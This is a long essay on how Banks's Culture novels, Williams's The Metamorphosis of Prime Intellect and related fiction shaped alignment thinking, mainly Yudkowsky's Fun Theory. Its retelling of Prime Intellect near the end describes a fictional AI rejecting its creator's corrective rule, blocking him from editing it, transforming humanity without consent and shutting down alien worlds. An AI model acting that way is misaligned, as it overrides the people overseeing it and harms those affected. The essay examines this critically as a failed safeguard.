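# How utopian AI fiction shaped the alignment community's ideas of a good future

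## The stories, their readers, and what counts as influence

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems act on the values their makers intend, or on good ones. The alignment community is a loose group of researchers, writers and forum readers who work on the problem or argue about it. Many of them gather on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of their writing is about how a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human in almost every field, could go wrong. When they discuss what life would be like if it went right, they often bring up three works of fiction: the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* by the American programmer Roger Williams, and *Friendship is Optimal* by the pseudonymous author Iceman.

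In all three, humans live in the care of machines that can meet nearly any material need. The Culture needs the longest introduction because later arguments about meaning, power and intervention all depend on details of how its people live.

### The Culture

Banks invented the Culture in the 1970s to solve a plotting problem. He told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him by email in 2010 for her doctorate on the novels, that he had a formidable mercenary called Zakalwe and wanted him on the side of the good guys. So he made the Culture a broadly decent employer that would still hire such a man for dirty work. The Culture first appeared in print in *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, before Zakalwe's own book, *Use of Weapons*.

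Banks described the Culture most fully in an essay, *A few notes on The Culture*, which covers the society's economy, politics, bodies and habitats. His friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted the original to the online discussion network Usenet on 10 August 1994. In the essay, the Culture is a federation of seven or eight humanoid species and their AIs, about nine thousand years old, with thirty trillion people scattered thinly through our galaxy. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings some three million kilometres across, each circling a star.

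Iain M. Banks's Culture is a post-scarcity society, where goods are so plentiful that nobody has to ration them. Its people have no money or private property. Computers well short of consciousness run the automated factories that make what people want, so nobody, human or machine, has to toil for anyone else. When a process needs intelligent supervision, people and conscious machines provide it for pleasure. Banks thought a society could adjust the amount of this work to how much its members want to do, since people hate to feel exploited but "also hate to feel useless". He considered balancing freedom with the need to feel useful one of the main tasks in running a contented civilisation, and he did not claim that abundance settles it.

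Genetic changes give Culture humans control over pain, glands that secrete mood-altering drugs on command, and the ability to change sex over about a year. They usually live for three and a half to four centuries. They can choose biological immortality, storage for later revival, or transcription into an AI, but most decline because the prevailing view is that death gives shape to life. Nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and it has no laws, only manners, which people enforce by means such as withholding party invitations. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent a second killing.

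The Minds are the superintelligences that run the great ships and many of the habitats. Banks put the status of humans aboard a Mind's ship "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Formally, the citizens rule themselves. Anyone may call a referendum on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. In practice, a supervisory machine usually carries out the result, and on a ship even the most arrogant Mind will, as Banks put it, at least pretend to listen when its guests suggest a detour. Critics have noticed how much power the phrase "supervisory machine" conceals. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* flatly describes the Minds as governing the worlds on which Culture citizens live.

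Banks explains the Minds' interest in humans partly by their design. Earlier AIs build new ones, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to find existence rewarding. He conceded that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but suggested that their software might be open to some adjustment on this point, and he proceeded on the assumption that they would cooperate. He also told Conyers (2011), in *In conversation with David Conyers*, that he had so far resisted explaining how the Culture came to combine colossal power with extreme decency. Combining the two is the hard part for anyone who works on alignment, and the novels begin after it has been done.

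The Culture deals with other civilisations through a section called Contact, which finds them, studies them and sometimes intervenes in their affairs. In the essay, Banks calls a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty and has the Culture's citizens draw a vicarious sense of usefulness from Contact's good works. Contact includes Special Circumstances, the covert service that manipulates other societies for ends it judges good and employs people like Zakalwe. Officially, the Culture justifies its meddling by claiming it can prove, from a very long statistical record, that it usually helps. In *Look to Windward*, however, an intervention sets off a civil war among a people called the Chelgrians. Banks told Roberts that the Culture admits the mistake and feeds it back into the statistics.

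Most of the novels are set at these edges. Banks told Conyers that trillions of people having a guilt-free good time would be boring to write about, so readers see far more of the wars and intrigues than of an ordinary week on an Orbital, which skews what they can take from the books.

### Whether Banks meant it

Banks liked the utopia he invented, which matters because writers often create utopias to discredit them. Asked in Time's *Iain Banks*, an interview about his novel *Matter*, whether the Culture was a utopia and whether he would live there, he answered, "Good grief yes, to both!" CNN asked him a similar question in a May 2008 interview, which Hachette advertised in *Iain Banks video interview on CNN.com* (2008). A blog post from the same month, *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (Hokstad, 2008), quotes his reply, in which he called the Culture "my secular heaven" and added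 that it was his own personal utopia and that he had not surveyed anyone else's. In the 1994 essay, Banks conceded that drug glands and easy sex changes are partly wish-fulfilment, but defended wish-fulfilment as one of the things civilisation is for.

Banks was less comfortable with Special Circumstances. In GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, a reader interview, he compared its reasoning to that of people who ran the gulags and at first believed they were creating a better society. He said he would like the Culture to live up more fully to the principle that one must not do such things. He told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint", and he suspected that *Homo sapiens* would need both strong AI and serious genetic modification before it could aspire to anything like it. A reader can therefore cite Banks with some confidence in support of the Culture's way of life,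 but with much less in support of its foreign policy.

### The other two stories and their readers

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a near-omnipotent computer bound by a literal reading of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics makes everyone immortal. The heroine, Caroline, can have anything she wants, but she doesn't feel that her life has meaning. *Friendship is Optimal* is fan fiction, based on the cartoon franchise My Little Pony, about a superintelligence called CelestAI that exists to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies" and succeeds.

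The readers of these books have long overlapped with the alignment community. Williams wrote for Kuro5hin, a discussion site with a technical readership, from 2001 to 2007, and by his account its users persuaded him to put his novel online there. The reviewer who introduced it to Slashdot, a larger technology site, described it as a novel about the Singularity, the hoped-for or feared moment when smarter-than-human AI transforms the world. The Singularity was then Yudkowsky's subject too. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recommends the book on his website. Banks had read *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's book about machine descendants of humanity. These cases show that some people belonged to both audiences, but not how many.

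They also leave open whether the reading made any difference. Banks told Roberts that Moravec's *Mind Children* had impressed him, but he could not recall it changing his mind or giving him any new ideas. Without that statement, a critic could have argued plausibly that Moravec influenced the Minds, only because Banks owned the book.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a story shaped an idea rest on evidence of very different strength, and it helps to sort it into four grades.

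The best evidence of influence is a writer naming a work and using it as a premise or a target in an argument. Yudkowsky (2002) gives a small example in *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early essay on whether immortals would run out of enjoyable things to do. He asks whether people would have to edit out their capacity for boredom and spend a thousand years carving table legs, an image he credits to *Permutation City*, a 1994 novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. A fair way to test how much an argument depends on a story is to remove the story and see whether the argument still holds. Yudkowsky's question about boredom would still make sense without Egan's table legs, though it would be less vivid. An argument supported only by what happens to a character would fail the test.

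Testimony comes next, where an author calls a work formative. It can reveal influences that left no trace on the page, but it depends on memory and on how people like to present themselves. Banks's account of his debt to Larry Niven's *Ringworld* is good evidence because he could say exactly what he took (the Orbital is a smaller Ringworld without the shadow squares). His account of M. John Harrison's *The Centauri Device* is weaker evidence. Asked how far Harrison's work had influenced him, he said a great deal, but then said he could not remember consciously thinking of the book while writing *Consider Phlebas*. When the head of an AI company says that a novel shaped him, it is useful to ask what specifically he got from it.

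Two texts may also share a theme without citation. In his essay, Banks considers a machine that could turn the whole universe into copies of itself, and asks where the fun would be in that. He expected any real AI to find the idea mad and, worse, boring. Alignment writers later spent years considering machines that fill the universe with something worthless, and generally concluded that a machine's intelligence would not stop it from doing so. Without a citation, they may not have been answering Banks, even though the theme is so similar and they disagree with him. The self-copying machine was an old idea that both could have met elsewhere, so the resemblance is only a reason to look there for better evidence of influence.

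The last and weakest kind of link is one that a later reader draws. The Time interviewer had read *Look to Windward* shortly before 11 September 2001, and asked Banks about the parallel between the attacks and the novel's plot, which involves terrorism against a rich, meddling civilisation. Banks said the comparison had struck him too, but he had written the book before the attacks and it was in no way a response to them. Such links show how a reader understood a book, but not where the original idea came from. They can still matter, because a community that reads a novel as a warning about AI will treat it as one whatever the novelist intended.

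### Why dates matter

Dates are the first thing to check because they can easily rule out influence, though they can never prove it. One date per work is often too few. Williams, for example, finished his novel years before the public could read it, and his later commentary on it belongs to a different stage of the debate.

| Date | Work | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Consider Phlebas*, Banks | First published Culture novel |
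| 1994 | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams | Written; not yet public |
| August 1994 | *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks | Essay describing the society |
| January 2002 | *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky | Early essay on endless enjoyment |
| 2002 (one source gives January 2003) | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams | Published online |
| January 2009 | The Fun Theory Sequence, Yudkowsky | Series of essays that replaced the 2002 one |
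| 2012 | *Friendship is Optimal*, Iceman | Fan fiction about a superintelligence |
| 2024 | *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom | Philosopher's book on life after all problems are solved |
| 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei | Essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic |

The two entries for 2002, Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and Yudkowsky's essay, both deal with people who can have anything and may find that they have nothing to do, but the available dates don't show that the novel came out first. Yudkowsky dated his page 25 January 2002. Williams's site carries a copyright line for 1994 and 2002 and gives no month. The publisher's blurb on Tattered Cover's page for the novel gives January 2003 as the date of its free release. The Slashdot user loucura! described the novel as already online in a review that readers were commenting on by 21 February 2003.

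If the copyright line has the year right, Yudkowsky could have read Prime Intellect online in time for his 2002 essay only if it appeared in the first three and a half weeks of that year. If the blurb is right, the novel came out a year too late. Williams had shown the manuscript to a few friends, so Yudkowsky could conceivably have read it privately before then, but claiming this would require testimony, and he credits Egan's novel instead. On this evidence, Prime Intellect was not a source for the essay.

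There is a better case for influence in the opposite direction, from the theory to the novelist. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a commentary on his own novel, Williams remarks that people had begun planning for such a transition since he wrote the book. He discusses "Friendliness" and "Seed AI" in those planners' vocabulary, and under the heading "Fun Theory" he writes about the pleasure of solving a Rubik's Cube, an example that Yudkowsky's essay also uses. He never names Yudkowsky, and his page has no date beyond the same copyright line, so strictly this is still a shared theme without citation. But the shared heading and example are unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely the novel came first, then the theory, then Williams's reply to it. The novel had been online for at least six years by the time of the Fun Theory Sequence in 2009, so the dates leave open the possibility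 that the novel influenced the Sequence.

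## How criticism of the Culture entered Fun Theory

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's account of what would make a very long life in a world without want worth living. It began with a worry about boredom, and Banks does not appear in the first version. Yudkowsky brought in the Culture nearly seven years later, when he already had most of the standards he judged it by.

### Running out of fun

In his January 2002 essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky considered two reasons to fear that immortals would run out of fun. A mind much smarter than ours might generalise so well that every problem looked like one it had already solved. And a mind with complete knowledge of itself and complete power to rewrite itself, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called "autopotent", might examine its own lowest level, see only mechanical steps and lose interest. Yudkowsky called blind repetition "sphexishness",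 a word he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He wanted to show that a mind could avoid such repetition for ever without switching off its capacity to notice it, which Egan's table-leg carver had done.

Yudkowsky explained the problem of generalising with a Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one must work out some deep ideas to solve it, but solving it again is relaxing at best because there is nothing left to discover. A smarter mind uses up such puzzles faster, and may be bored by a four-dimensional cube that a human would find wholly new. But it can also take on problems that humans can't understand at all. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from apes to humans, which made some old problems boring and opened up a larger set of new ones. He conjectured that "fun space", the range of problems a mind can enjoy, grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly. He admitted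 that he lacked the mathematics to demonstrate this. To answer the fear that fun would run out, though, he needed only one inexhaustible kind.

An autopotent mind has a simpler remedy, which is to exempt its low-level operations from boredom when it redesigns itself, much as a person's visual cortex doesn't get bored with processing images. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) extends the exemption to high-level values. A mind should not tire of breathing or of valuing other minds, and should look for novelty in the activities between those extremes.

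Puzzles alone might not hold anyone's interest for a million years, so Yudkowsky proposed attaching emotional drives to them, with rewards for each stage of the work as well as for the solution. He called the combination of these drives and an endless supply of new problems "Infinite Fun Space". In Banks's *Excession* (1996), the Minds use the same phrase for the imagined universes in which they amuse themselves. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky took it from Banks. Three matching words on the same subject are better evidence of borrowing than a shared theme, but Yudkowsky builds the phrase from his own terms, "Fun Space" and "Food Space", and he credits much smaller borrowings from Hofstadter, Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He may have forgotten where he read the phrase, or never have read it, but his argument doesn't depend on its origin.

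A friendlier universe raised a problem that Yudkowsky found harder. By 2002 he had seen that if everyone is safe, nobody will ever save a loved one's life, and people may have little to offer each other that they couldn't get alone. He suggested multiplayer games with prizes that some players badly want and can't win without help. He also considered simulations in which people rescue a partner played by an AI puppet, but thought it might be self-delusion to arrange to feel real desperation over a danger they knew was fake. Contact was Banks's answer to the lack of people to rescue, but Yudkowsky did not discuss it.

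Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of essays that began in December 2008. *Complex Novelty* (2008) opens with a passage from Egan's *Permutation City* about Peer, an upload (a person whose mind runs on a computer instead of a brain) who has come to love carving table legs and has finished 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying and told readers they could think of the whole series as his reply to Egan. In a parenthesis, he also promised to explain what was wrong with Banks's Culture and how to fix it.

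In this essay Yudkowsky relied on a weaker claim about how fast fun space grows. The number of problems a mind can represent rises exponentially with its size, but only those between the trivial and the impossible are fun, and solving one uses up some of the fun in similar ones. Even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only as the square of the mind's size, he argued, there would be far more than anyone could get through before moving up a level. He also saw a hint that deep insights never run out in the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it halts. No single program can solve this for machines of every size. He considered this suggestive but not conclusive evidence that larger machines keep behaving in ways that earlier lessons don't cover.

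A reader of *Complex Novelty* replied that solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was no better than turning the nth table leg. This is a good objection, because an endless supply of new problems may include none worth solving. Yudkowsky conceded that novelty was only one of the things missing from Peer's life. To find the others, he needed to consider a society that had plenty to do but still seemed to lack something.

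### The one to beat

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (29 December 2008) opens with a passage from *Consider Phlebas* about the Culture's wealth and the one desire it cannot satisfy from within, the urge not to feel useless. He wrote that if you mention science-fictional utopias to any halfway sophisticated audience, someone will bring up the Culture, so Banks is "the one to beat". He also admired the books as novels. *Consider Phlebas* introduces the Culture through an enemy who thinks it means the end of life's meaning, and Yudkowsky thought this ambivalence kept the books from being either utopian or dystopian tracts. The essay is among the strongest evidence of the Culture's influence, and he reread *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games* before writing it.

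His early complaints apply standards he had set out over the previous ten days. The Culture's games are enormously complicated but have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. The future holds little for citizens to be curious about. Nobody lives by their own strength, because anyone can ask a Mind for what they want and get it. Yudkowsky would have preferred a Mind that sometimes told people to work things out for themselves. It seemed obvious to him that the humans should grow into Minds over time. Instead they get no smarter with age and eventually choose to die, and he suspected that the two facts were connected.

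Several readers disputed this picture in replies to the post. One pointed out that citizens compete to join Contact and Special Circumstances, and that *Matter* describes what the upgrades feel like to a new agent. Another recalled a scene in *Look to Windward* in which the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, apparently with ease, but it argues that this doesn't diminish his achievement, comparing it to climbing a mountain whose summit one could reach by helicopter. A third remarked that people call a plumber when a tap breaks and don't brood over their lost self-reliance.

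These are fair points against self-reliance as a general rule. People want to do some things themselves and are glad to hand over the rest, and the Culture lets them choose. But a symphony is an easy case for Banks, because part of its value lies in who wrote it. Rescue is a harder case, because the person in danger mostly cares that help arrives in time, and the Culture bases its claim to be useful on that kind of work.

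The argument over why Culture humans don't grow centred on Subliming, the process in Banks's later novels by which advanced civilisations leave the ordinary universe for an existence that those left behind can't understand. A commenter called Ramarren suggested that Subliming fully explains the lack of growth, because people who want to become something greater leave before they can change the Culture, and those who remain are content to stay human.

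Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that Banks had added Subliming later and that it made nonsense of the earlier books. If greater intelligence was so easy to get, he asked, why hadn't the Culture or its enemies, the Idirans, used it to win their war? He refused to count *Excession* as part of the series. Another commenter, luzr, answered that *Consider Phlebas* already has a civilisation that fits the description, the Dra'Azon. Yudkowsky, who had the book to hand, replied that neither the word "Subliming" nor the idea of deliberately refusing to advance faster appears in it. A later reader noted that Subliming would be useless in a war, since those who do it stop caring about this universe.

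Ramarren's explanation works if one accepts the later books. It accounts for who stays, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint, because people must still either remain roughly human or vanish, with no way to grow while keeping their friends. Banks's 1994 essay did offer another option, transcription into an AI, though most citizens decline it. On that account, the lack of growth is a custom, and Yudkowsky is objecting to what the Culture's people want. He is also objecting specifically to the Culture of Banks's first two novels about it.

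### An extra lion

Yudkowsky considered all this secondary. He wrote that the Culture's main problem was the same as Narnia's. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, the lion Aslan gathers an army before the four children arrive, then defeats the White Witch while the children merely accompany him. Lewis could have left Aslan out and had the children lead the army themselves. "This story has an extra lion", Yudkowsky concluded, and the Minds play the same role in the Culture.

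Yudkowsky distinguished this from the more familiar criticism that the Minds manipulate people and use them as pawns. His objection would apply even to Minds that never meddled, so good laws against meddling wouldn't resolve it. He asked whether readers would prefer to have the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without Minds around to take over the role of main character. When an imaginary opponent in the essay protested that you can't remove the Minds and keep everything else, he answered that the Minds were then a necessary evil. He didn't object to the existence of superior beings. He thought the universe was large enough to contain vast numbers of them already, and minded only having them nearby, on the same playing field.

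One defender of the Minds argued that humans need them, because people hungry for power have wrecked every civilisation so far and something has to protect the rest of us from the next usurper. If that is right, a Culture without Minds would soon stop being the Culture. But it doesn't follow that whatever restrains tyrants must have a personality, a sense of humour and a leading part in events. The same defender noted that the Culture greatly respects a handful of humans who can make the right decision every time, though that respect does little for the trillions of others.

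The commenter luzr attacked the comparison between the Minds and Aslan. He argued that Aslan came before the people of Narnia, whereas humans (or machines that humans made) built the Minds, so the Minds belong to the story of human intelligence in a way that Aslan doesn't. He added that there is only one Aslan, with one fixed plan, while the Culture has millions of Minds and no single goal. Luzr also wondered why anyone should care about losing the lead role, writing "I will not be the main character of the story anyway".

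It is hard to answer that last remark with the Aslan argument alone. Readers dislike Aslan's role partly because they expect a novel about four children to be the children's story. Most people have no similar reason to expect a central role in life, and they already live among others who are cleverer, richer and more important. Yudkowsky also needs to claim that a gap is worse if no effort could ever close it. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human psychology, which neither Banks's fiction nor Lewis's can establish.

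A commenter Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, presumably the economist Robin Hanson, on whose blog the series first ran, broadened the complaint. He saw no point in hearing Yudkowsky's wish lists without arguments that engaged with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he had described his problem with the Culture and given Narnia as a simplified case where it was especially stark. He wasn't sure what an argument about what we ultimately want could be beyond "sharing the mental images that invoke your preferences". He wanted to keep people from turning away from transhumanism, or from life itself, because they couldn't imagine a future in which they would be happy. He also wanted to argue against religion by showing that the present world was not designed for human flourishing.

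Yudkowsky's answer makes fiction more than an illustration. If the evidence is how people react when they imagine a world, then the novels give them worlds to react to, and the reaction of a reader who likes the Culture counts as much as Yudkowsky's. Several readers did like it, and one told him to go and live where he was needed, "but please send me to the Culture". That reader knew the books only from the quotation in the post.

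### When the Minds do it better

Yudkowsky's last argument starts from the opening quotation, where Banks calls good works the Culture's "sole justification" for the easy, hedonistic life its people enjoy. Yudkowsky found this morally unstable, because such a life is either good enough to justify itself or needs changing. He argued that rescuing others can't give it lasting meaning, since rescuers try to finish the job, and then no victims remain. If life were only about removing suffering, one might as well end all life. The Culture's Minds could also do the good works better and faster than its humans. A human agent of Contact therefore has a role that someone else handed over to make them feel useful, and Yudkowsky didn't think people could build a life on that.

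This is the strongest part of the essay because it shows the Culture failing by its own standard. It is also the part that relies most on Banks. In 2002 Yudkowsky had worried about the shortage of victims, but the idea of people clinging to rescue work that their machines could do without them comes from Banks's novels.

However, he passed over the fact that Banks attributes the urge not to feel useless to the machines as well as to the humans. Julian Morrison, another commenter, came close to this point when he wrote that the Culture's real problem was a lack of things "for anybody to do". As he saw it, a human could dabble in obsolete skills, and a Mind could drive a celestial truck or tinker with other people's civilisations. If he was right, people who grew into Minds would face the same problem on a larger scale. Yudkowsky asked him what would count as something to do in any possible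 reality, and Morrison didn't understand the question. Fun Theory's answer, that greater minds have more problems worth enjoying, addresses novelty rather than Morrison's question about worth.

One commenter under the post suggested that humans might stay useful even when Minds are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is more productive in every line of work. The next reply works through an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. For every widget, the Mind gives up two gadgets, and the human gives up only one. So if both are there anyway, the human should make widgets and leave the Mind more time for gadgets.

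The case changes when humans and Minds draw on the same resources. Suppose those figures are what a Mind or a human produces from one unit of matter or energy. Two Minds, each splitting its time equally, make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. A Mind and a human make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, so the unit used for the human adds only one widget. Comparative advantage explains how existing parties can best divide the work, but it is no reason to keep a worker in existence when the same materials could make a better one.

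In the Culture, matter and energy are practically unlimited, so the Minds don't need to save resources by replacing humans. They also don't need the extra goods humans could make. Abundance therefore protects humans from replacement but makes their labour pointless, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

### What to build first

Yudkowsky's practical conclusion was that the first superintelligence should, if at all possible, be one that we know is not sentient, meaning that it has no experiences and is not a person. He had made much of the case in the essays just before this one, without referring to the Culture. An AI that models people in enough detail might create conscious people inside itself, so its designers need a test that can show a given computation is definitely not a person. He thought that building a powerful machine without experiences was probably easier than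 finding that test, though he admitted some confusion on the point. He also argued that creating a new kind of sentient mind is an enormous step that nobody can undo.

The Culture gave Yudkowsky another reason not to create a sentient superintelligence. Its arrival alone might settle that humanity had given way to a successor, and he refused to make that decision for everyone alive. He connected this caution with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI act on what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He thought people might like to grow in intelligence themselves, at a pace that suited a good life, and decide later what other minds to create. New people could then start out as Minds, or have emotions that left them untroubled by greater beings around them. Until then, he argued, anyone with ordinary human emotions should not have to compete with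 superintelligences. Either the superintelligences should stay out of those people's part of the world, or the designers of human-level minds should give them a different emotional makeup.

Most of the case for a nonsentient machine would hold without Banks and Lewis, because it rests on the ethics of creating people. Their stories support the worry about being overshadowed, which nonsentience only partly addresses. A nonsentient machine can't be the main character, but if it finds the cure, wins the war and rescues the survivors before any human can act, it leaves people just as useless as a Mind would. So the machine must also hold back. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series for novelists and futurists, Yudkowsky accordingly asks for powerful AIs that are neither sentient nor meddlesome. He suggests that a good world could run on stable rules, the same for everyone, and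 leave people to plan their own lives within them.

Readers of *Amputation of Destiny* doubted whether anyone could build a safe AI without consciousness. One noted that we hardly know what causes consciousness, so it is too early to say whether such an AI is possible, or even desirable. Another warned that a developer with such demanding requirements might lose the race to one with lower standards. That risk is a reason not to act on the principle unilaterally, but it doesn't make the principle wrong.

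A commenter called Zubon gave the most troublesome reply. Zubon argued that if the nonsentient AI can help humans grow into Minds, at least one of six billion people will want to become one immediately, and for some people the ideal rate of growth will be very fast. That person would then overshadow everybody else, so the plan would only have replaced the Minds with a human. Zubon also found it an odd moral position to tell someone to stay slow because the neighbours aren't ready for anyone that clever.

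Yudkowsky had already answered this. If others on your playing field can grow as fast as they like, he argued, you may have to grow faster than you want just to keep up, so the pace of growth is a coordination problem. He offered two solutions that a singleton, a single power able to settle such matters for everyone, could impose. It could separate people who grow too quickly from the rest, or it could run people's minds at different speeds, so that those who improve a lot with each subjective year live through fewer of those years while the others catch up.

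A later reader objected that people care a great deal about how fast their minds run and whom they can talk to, so society would splinter. He also expected a lasting hierarchy, led by whoever started out most able or improved fastest. The more serious cost is political. A power that can slow a person's mind or separate them from others has more control over human lives than Banks's Minds usually claim. Yudkowsky was trying to get rid of the Aslan figure, but his single authority is closer to Aslan than the Minds are, since they are many and quarrel with each other. It would not want to be the hero, which answers the complaint about main characters. Luzr raised the political complaint by asking him, of life under such a singleton, "Will we be allowed to create the Culture?" Yudkowsky did not answer in the thread.

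The remaining option was to change the emotions. The reader who had objected to the different speeds suggested creating many new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive today could be exceptional in some community. Superintelligences would run simulated adventures for them, and some of the companions they met there would turn out to be real people, designed not to resent their false memories. This removes the rivalry by creating people who are content with lesser roles. It also brings back the staged rescues that had bothered Yudkowsky in 2002, and much of the deception now falls on the new people.

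### One law in thirty-one

*31 Laws of Fun* gives a rough measure of how large a part the Culture plays in Fun Theory, because Yudkowsky lists a source essay for each law and often an example. The Culture appears in one law, the fourteenth, alongside Narnia.

| Source or example | Laws | What Yudkowsky drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| The Culture and Narnia | 14 | People should not share a level field with vastly superior beings |
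| *Permutation City*, through *Complex Novelty* | 4, 5 | Life needs novelty, and minds should grow fast enough to absorb it |
| John C. Wright's *Golden Oecumene* novels | 18 | Constant dangerous temptation is not a gift |
| Video games | 3, 12 | Easier is not always better, and separate episodes don't make a life |
| Life in the ancestral environment | 6, 10, 15, 16 | People need physical engagement, skills of their own and small communities |
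| The psychology of choice | 17 | Extra options can leave people worse off |
| George Orwell on utopias | 25, 26 | A good world need not be quiet, and lifeless inhabitants point to a deeper flaw |

The table slightly understates Banks's role. The thirteenth law, against making citizens the pawns of more powerful gods, fits the Culture well, and the thirtieth, on a future that runs low on victims, repeats the argument about good works. But Yudkowsky draws the thirteenth from a different essay, and the thirtieth goes back to the problem he had raised in 2002. Even the fourteenth doesn't depend on the Culture, since Narnia illustrates the same point. The Culture is still the better test. Narnia has a witch to defeat, which gives Aslan a reason to intervene. In the Culture, the machines are kind and everyone is rich and healthy, so a reader who still feels that something is missing has fewer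 other things to blame.

In the fifteenth law, Yudkowsky makes much the same point about ordinary people as he had made about Minds. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where many could be the best at something, but now everyone competes with six billion others. By that reasoning, even a world without superintelligences would have much of the problem he found in the Culture.

The list also shows how much Yudkowsky had come to rely on storytelling. In 2002 he had told authors that they couldn't write about daily life after the Singularity in a way present-day readers would find fun, because human emotions suit a hostile universe, but seven years later he was giving them instructions. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* questioned tying the theory so closely to fiction, since he loved watching the medical drama *House* but would have hated to be anyone in it. Yudkowsky had partly allowed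 for this by writing that losing main-character status is bad in fiction and "probably" in real life.

His own laws give another reason for caution. He offers two remedies for being overshadowed, changing people's emotions or keeping the gods away, and adds that stories for human readers can use only the second. He also allows that a real society might abolish pain altogether, but says that a story can't. A reader who judges futures by how well they work as stories will therefore tend to favour those in which people still suffer a little, keep their current emotions and do the important work themselves.

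## Prime Intellect and the dispute over meaning without need

Yudkowsky complained that the Culture's people have too little left to do. In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a woman has a similar complaint and is ready to bring down her world over it. But a programming mistake also shaped that world, so it takes some care to tell how much of her misery comes from the mistake and how much from the abundance.

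### A rescue that never stops

Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds a series of talking machines that follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A machine may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. His largest machine, Prime Intellect, runs on chips that signal faster than light. When the company that paid for the project threatens to close it, Prime Intellect studies the chips for a use that might impress the company. Within a minute it has worked out a new physics, and soon it can move and reshape matter at any distance.

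In the second chapter of Williams's novel, Lawrence tries to limit this power through the Debugger, a program that lets him inspect and edit the machine's concepts. He makes it a serious First Law violation to alter a human without permission or to read a human's mind to predict behaviour, and the software accepts both rules. He then tries to forbid the machine to use any technology on a person's surroundings without permission, but the software rejects this rule because it conflicts with the First Law. In a nearby hospital, a 106-year-old cancer patient named Caroline Hubert is dying of a morphine overdose, and Prime Intellect has found her. Lawrence could still try to cut the power in the basement, but he loves what he has made and can't bring himself to.

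The safeguard fails because the machine tests each correction against the same law that Lawrence is trying to correct. He could limit its rescues only when nobody needed rescuing, but there are always hospital patients who do.

Prime Intellect restarts Caroline's heart, removes the morphine and deletes her tumours. It needs more computing power to keep treating her, so it copies its circuits into blocks of silicon. Then it reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that her remaining illness is old age, which will kill everyone unless stopped. Later, in what the characters call the Change, it moves humanity into a simulated world called Cyberspace, where nobody stays dead and it grants almost any wish. By then it has blocked Lawrence from editing its concepts, though he can still look at them.

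The worst result of the Change is the shutdown of some four hundred inhabited worlds, which has nothing to do with boredom. Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that excluded aliens, and Prime Intellect worked out that aliens might one day do to humans what it had already done to them. It shut the worlds down to remove that small risk. Lawrence calls the worlds inactive, and Caroline says they are dead.

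### What changes the machine's mind

Nearly six centuries later, Caroline lives in a bare room and is the most famous of the Death Jockeys, people who arrange painful deaths for themselves knowing that Prime Intellect will revive them. Most of the book's extreme violence and sex is part of this pastime. The Slashdot review of Williams's novel says she succeeds at it because, unlike the others, she really wants to die.

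Caroline decides to confront Lawrence, who lives on an artificial planet and sees only visitors who complete an ordeal. In two hundred years, eight people have completed it by repairing a damaged spaceship. Five of them were gamers who congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left. Caroline instead builds an outrigger canoe and rows and sails for 186 days, thinking of little else. When she arrives, she says that people in Cyberspace can only "mark time". Williams gives readers some reason to doubt her, since the gamers evidently found something to enjoy there and her own voyage absorbed her completely.

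Lawrence teaches her to read the machine's "Action Potentials". Each is a ratio, calculated separately for each of the Three Laws:

Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting

Prime Intellect must act when the ratio falls below one. The ratio for reversing the Change is about 4.6. It was 37 until Caroline drove her former nurse, AnneMarie, insane, and AnneMarie ended up having the machine stimulate her brain's pleasure centres without end. That worried Prime Intellect because it has no fixed definition of a human being. It roughly thinks of a human as something that began in a human body and keeps having desires for the machine to satisfy. Caroline points out that this is circular. If someone in AnneMarie's condition no longer counts as human, the Change has in effect killed her.

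Caroline starts talking to the machine and watches the number fall.

| What Prime Intellect hears | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.6 |
| To be human, a person needs "something to fight, to resist, to work for" | 3.8 |
| Reversing the Change might make some people human again, but it is too late for those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Nobody escapes from pleasure stimulation, and the machine has to help anyone who asks for it | 2.8 |
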